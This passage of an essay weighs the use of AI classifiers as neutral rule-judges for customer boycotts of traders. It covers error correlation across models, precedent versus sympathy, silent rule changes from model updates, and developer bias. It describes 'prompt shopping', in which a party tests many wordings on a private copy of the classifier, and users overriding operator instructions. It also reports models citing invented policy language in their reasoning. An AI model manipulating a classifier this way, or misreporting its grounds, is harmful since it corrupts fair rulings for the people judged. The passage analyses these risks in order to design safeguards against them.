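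Real errors would fall somewhere between these cases, because copies of one model share its weaknesses. SafePyramid examined mistakes by GPT-5.5 and other models and found that a model sometimes treated a chatbot as endorsing a claim it had only quoted or denied. Every customer using such a model might condemn a trader for warning that other sellers pour short measure. In an insurance dispute used by Purushothama and colleagues, a sculptor's bathtub cracked and leaked paint through the floor, and her policy covered a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured paying her, but only 17% of the people surveyed did.

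Using several different models gives some protection against error. If three models each err independently 5% of the time, a majority of them will be wrong only 0.7% of the time. But real models' errors aren't fully independent. In the test of 500 legal questions, all three models changed their answers on 24 questions, about twice the 11.5 expected by chance. Most of the instability was still specific to a single model, so a panel should help, though less than it would if the errors were independent.

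### Precedent and sympathy

A neutral body's verdict should not depend on who is asking or how likeable the parties are. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago Law School tested this by giving GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal, repeating an experiment first run on 31 US federal judges. They varied how sympathetically the case described the defendant and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy didn't, roughly the opposite of how the judges had behaved.

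By Hadfield and Weingast's standard, the model was the better classifier, because Ruth can look up a precedent but can't easily predict how much sympathy a judge will feel. Posner and Saran drew the opposite conclusion. In a passage that the US bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton quotes, they call the judges' apparent weakness a strength, because judges can depart from a rule when following it would have bad results. They also note that GPT decided much as law students did, and few people would rather be judged by a student.

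The two views reflect different needs. A customer deciding whether to boycott mainly wants to know what everybody else will do, while a trader who broke a rule to save someone's life wants a judge who will make an exception. The experiment also used only one case, and resistance to sympathy doesn't guarantee impartiality, since Purushothama and colleagues' results suggest that irrelevant changes in wording can still sway a model.

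### When an update changes the law

Developers replace their models often. If the elders switch to a new version and leave the rulebook alone, some acts that were permitted will become forbidden without anyone having voted on the change. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b got 32.5% of the items in the multi-policy test right, and that gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, a retrained version of it, got 46.3%. The two must therefore have ruled differently on at least 13.8% of the items, or about one in seven.

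The new rulings were better on average, but boycotters also need rules that last. If an update lowers Omar's convergence from 0.6 to below 0.11, he will regret joining the boycott. A trader, by contrast, can run next month's deliveries through the new version.

Conversely, the town can change its rules while the classifier's rulings stay the same. *LPG* describes an experiment in which researchers deleted from a policy only the rules that a message had broken, so that the message became acceptable. A small general-purpose model that reasoned before answering then labelled the message safe 82% of the time. DynaGuard-8B, which was built to apply custom policies, labelled it safe only 36% of the time. It seems to have relied heavily on ideas of wrongdoing from its training. If a town with such a classifier repealed its ban on selling oil on holy days, customers' agents could go on boycotting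 the sellers.

Reading the model's reasoning won't always reveal this. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's written reasoning can include policy language that nobody gave the model, so it may cite a rule that isn't in the rulebook and mislead people who rely on it to predict the next ruling.

### Who trains the classifier

Training a capable model is expensive, so the classifier would probably come from a large AI company. That company may also sell agents that trade in the market. It would then judge its own customers and their competitors, and it could build in a bias that nobody would find by reading the rulebook.

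A model might also favour answers that resemble its own, even if nobody intended it to. *SpecEval* (2025) offers limited reassurance. It had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google judge whether their own developers' models followed those developers' published rules. Their scores were not very different from the average across all three companies' judges. But each average included the developer's own judge, which brings the two figures closer, and the three judges might share a bias towards AI-written answers. The models also had nothing to gain from favouring their own developers. A better test for a market would show a classifier the same act twice, attributed once to its developer's agent and once to a rival's.

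Publishing the model lets anyone test it on invented disputes. A rival company could submit a million of them and publish the results, which nobody could do with a panel of elders.

### Accounts written for the model

The same openness lets a dishonest trader describe a doubtful delivery in many ways, run each description through a private copy of the classifier, and submit the one that gets the best result. If each wording has an independent 5% chance of producing the wrong label, 14 attempts give the trader a better than even chance of finding one that does. Purushothama and colleagues warn of such "prompt shopping" by parties to lawsuits. Lawyers before a human judge also choose their words carefully, but they can't test different wordings on the judge beforehand.

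A trader could also search for new kinds of conduct that customers would hate but the classifier permits. A fixed model will keep permitting such conduct until somebody amends the rulebook, whereas elders who saw it once could condemn it the next time.

People can also try to manipulate a model directly, and they sometimes succeed. In one OpenAI test where a user's message conflicted with the operator's instructions, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model followed the operator 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%. The test used the models as chatbots, which OpenAI advises against, so it only roughly indicates how they would perform as classifiers. Still, a party to a dispute has a much stronger motive to manipulate the classifier than an ordinary user.

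The classifier would be harder to exploit if neither party controlled its input. The elders could fix the wording of the question, take accounts from both sides, and use records such as delivery receipts where they exist. Somebody would then have to settle disputed facts, which takes much longer than running the model.

### Fixed versions, precedents and appeals

Freezing the model is the simplest protection against unannounced changes in the law. Customers can keep the old version of a downloadable model, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, even if the developer withdraws it. If the model runs only on a company's own computers, customers depend on the company to keep it available. But a frozen model keeps its mistakes, and cheats have more time to find them. The elders could instead schedule updates, publish a list of the rulings that would change, and give traders and customers time to object.

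Clearer instructions can reduce disagreement between models. He et al. told their five models how to interpret a rule, using principles that American courts apply to statutes. Some instructions called for a narrow reading and others for a broad one. Most of them made the models more consistent on the five most contentious rules, though the most effective instruction varied by rule. Automatically rewriting vague rules also reduced disagreement. Neither method ensures that the customers would accept the answer the models agree on.

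Published precedents would settle individual questions for good. Once the elders had ruled that a summer pint needs no topping up, agents could look up that decision instead of asking the model again. GPT-4o's tendency to follow precedent suggests a model would extend such rulings to similar cases. But it would have to decide which cases were similar, and a mistaken precedent could lead to errors in many later cases.

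A human court of appeal could overrule both the model and its precedents, and make exceptions that the rulebook didn't foresee. If every case that divided the three judges of OpenAI's rules went to appeal, the court would receive about 42% of all cases. It couldn't hear everything, so it would probably have to concentrate on cases with high stakes or wide effects and leave many small errors uncorrected. It would also have to decide whether customers should boycott a trader while an appeal is pending. A boycott may put an innocent trader out of business before the court rules, but delaying it until the ruling would give every cheat a reason to appeal.
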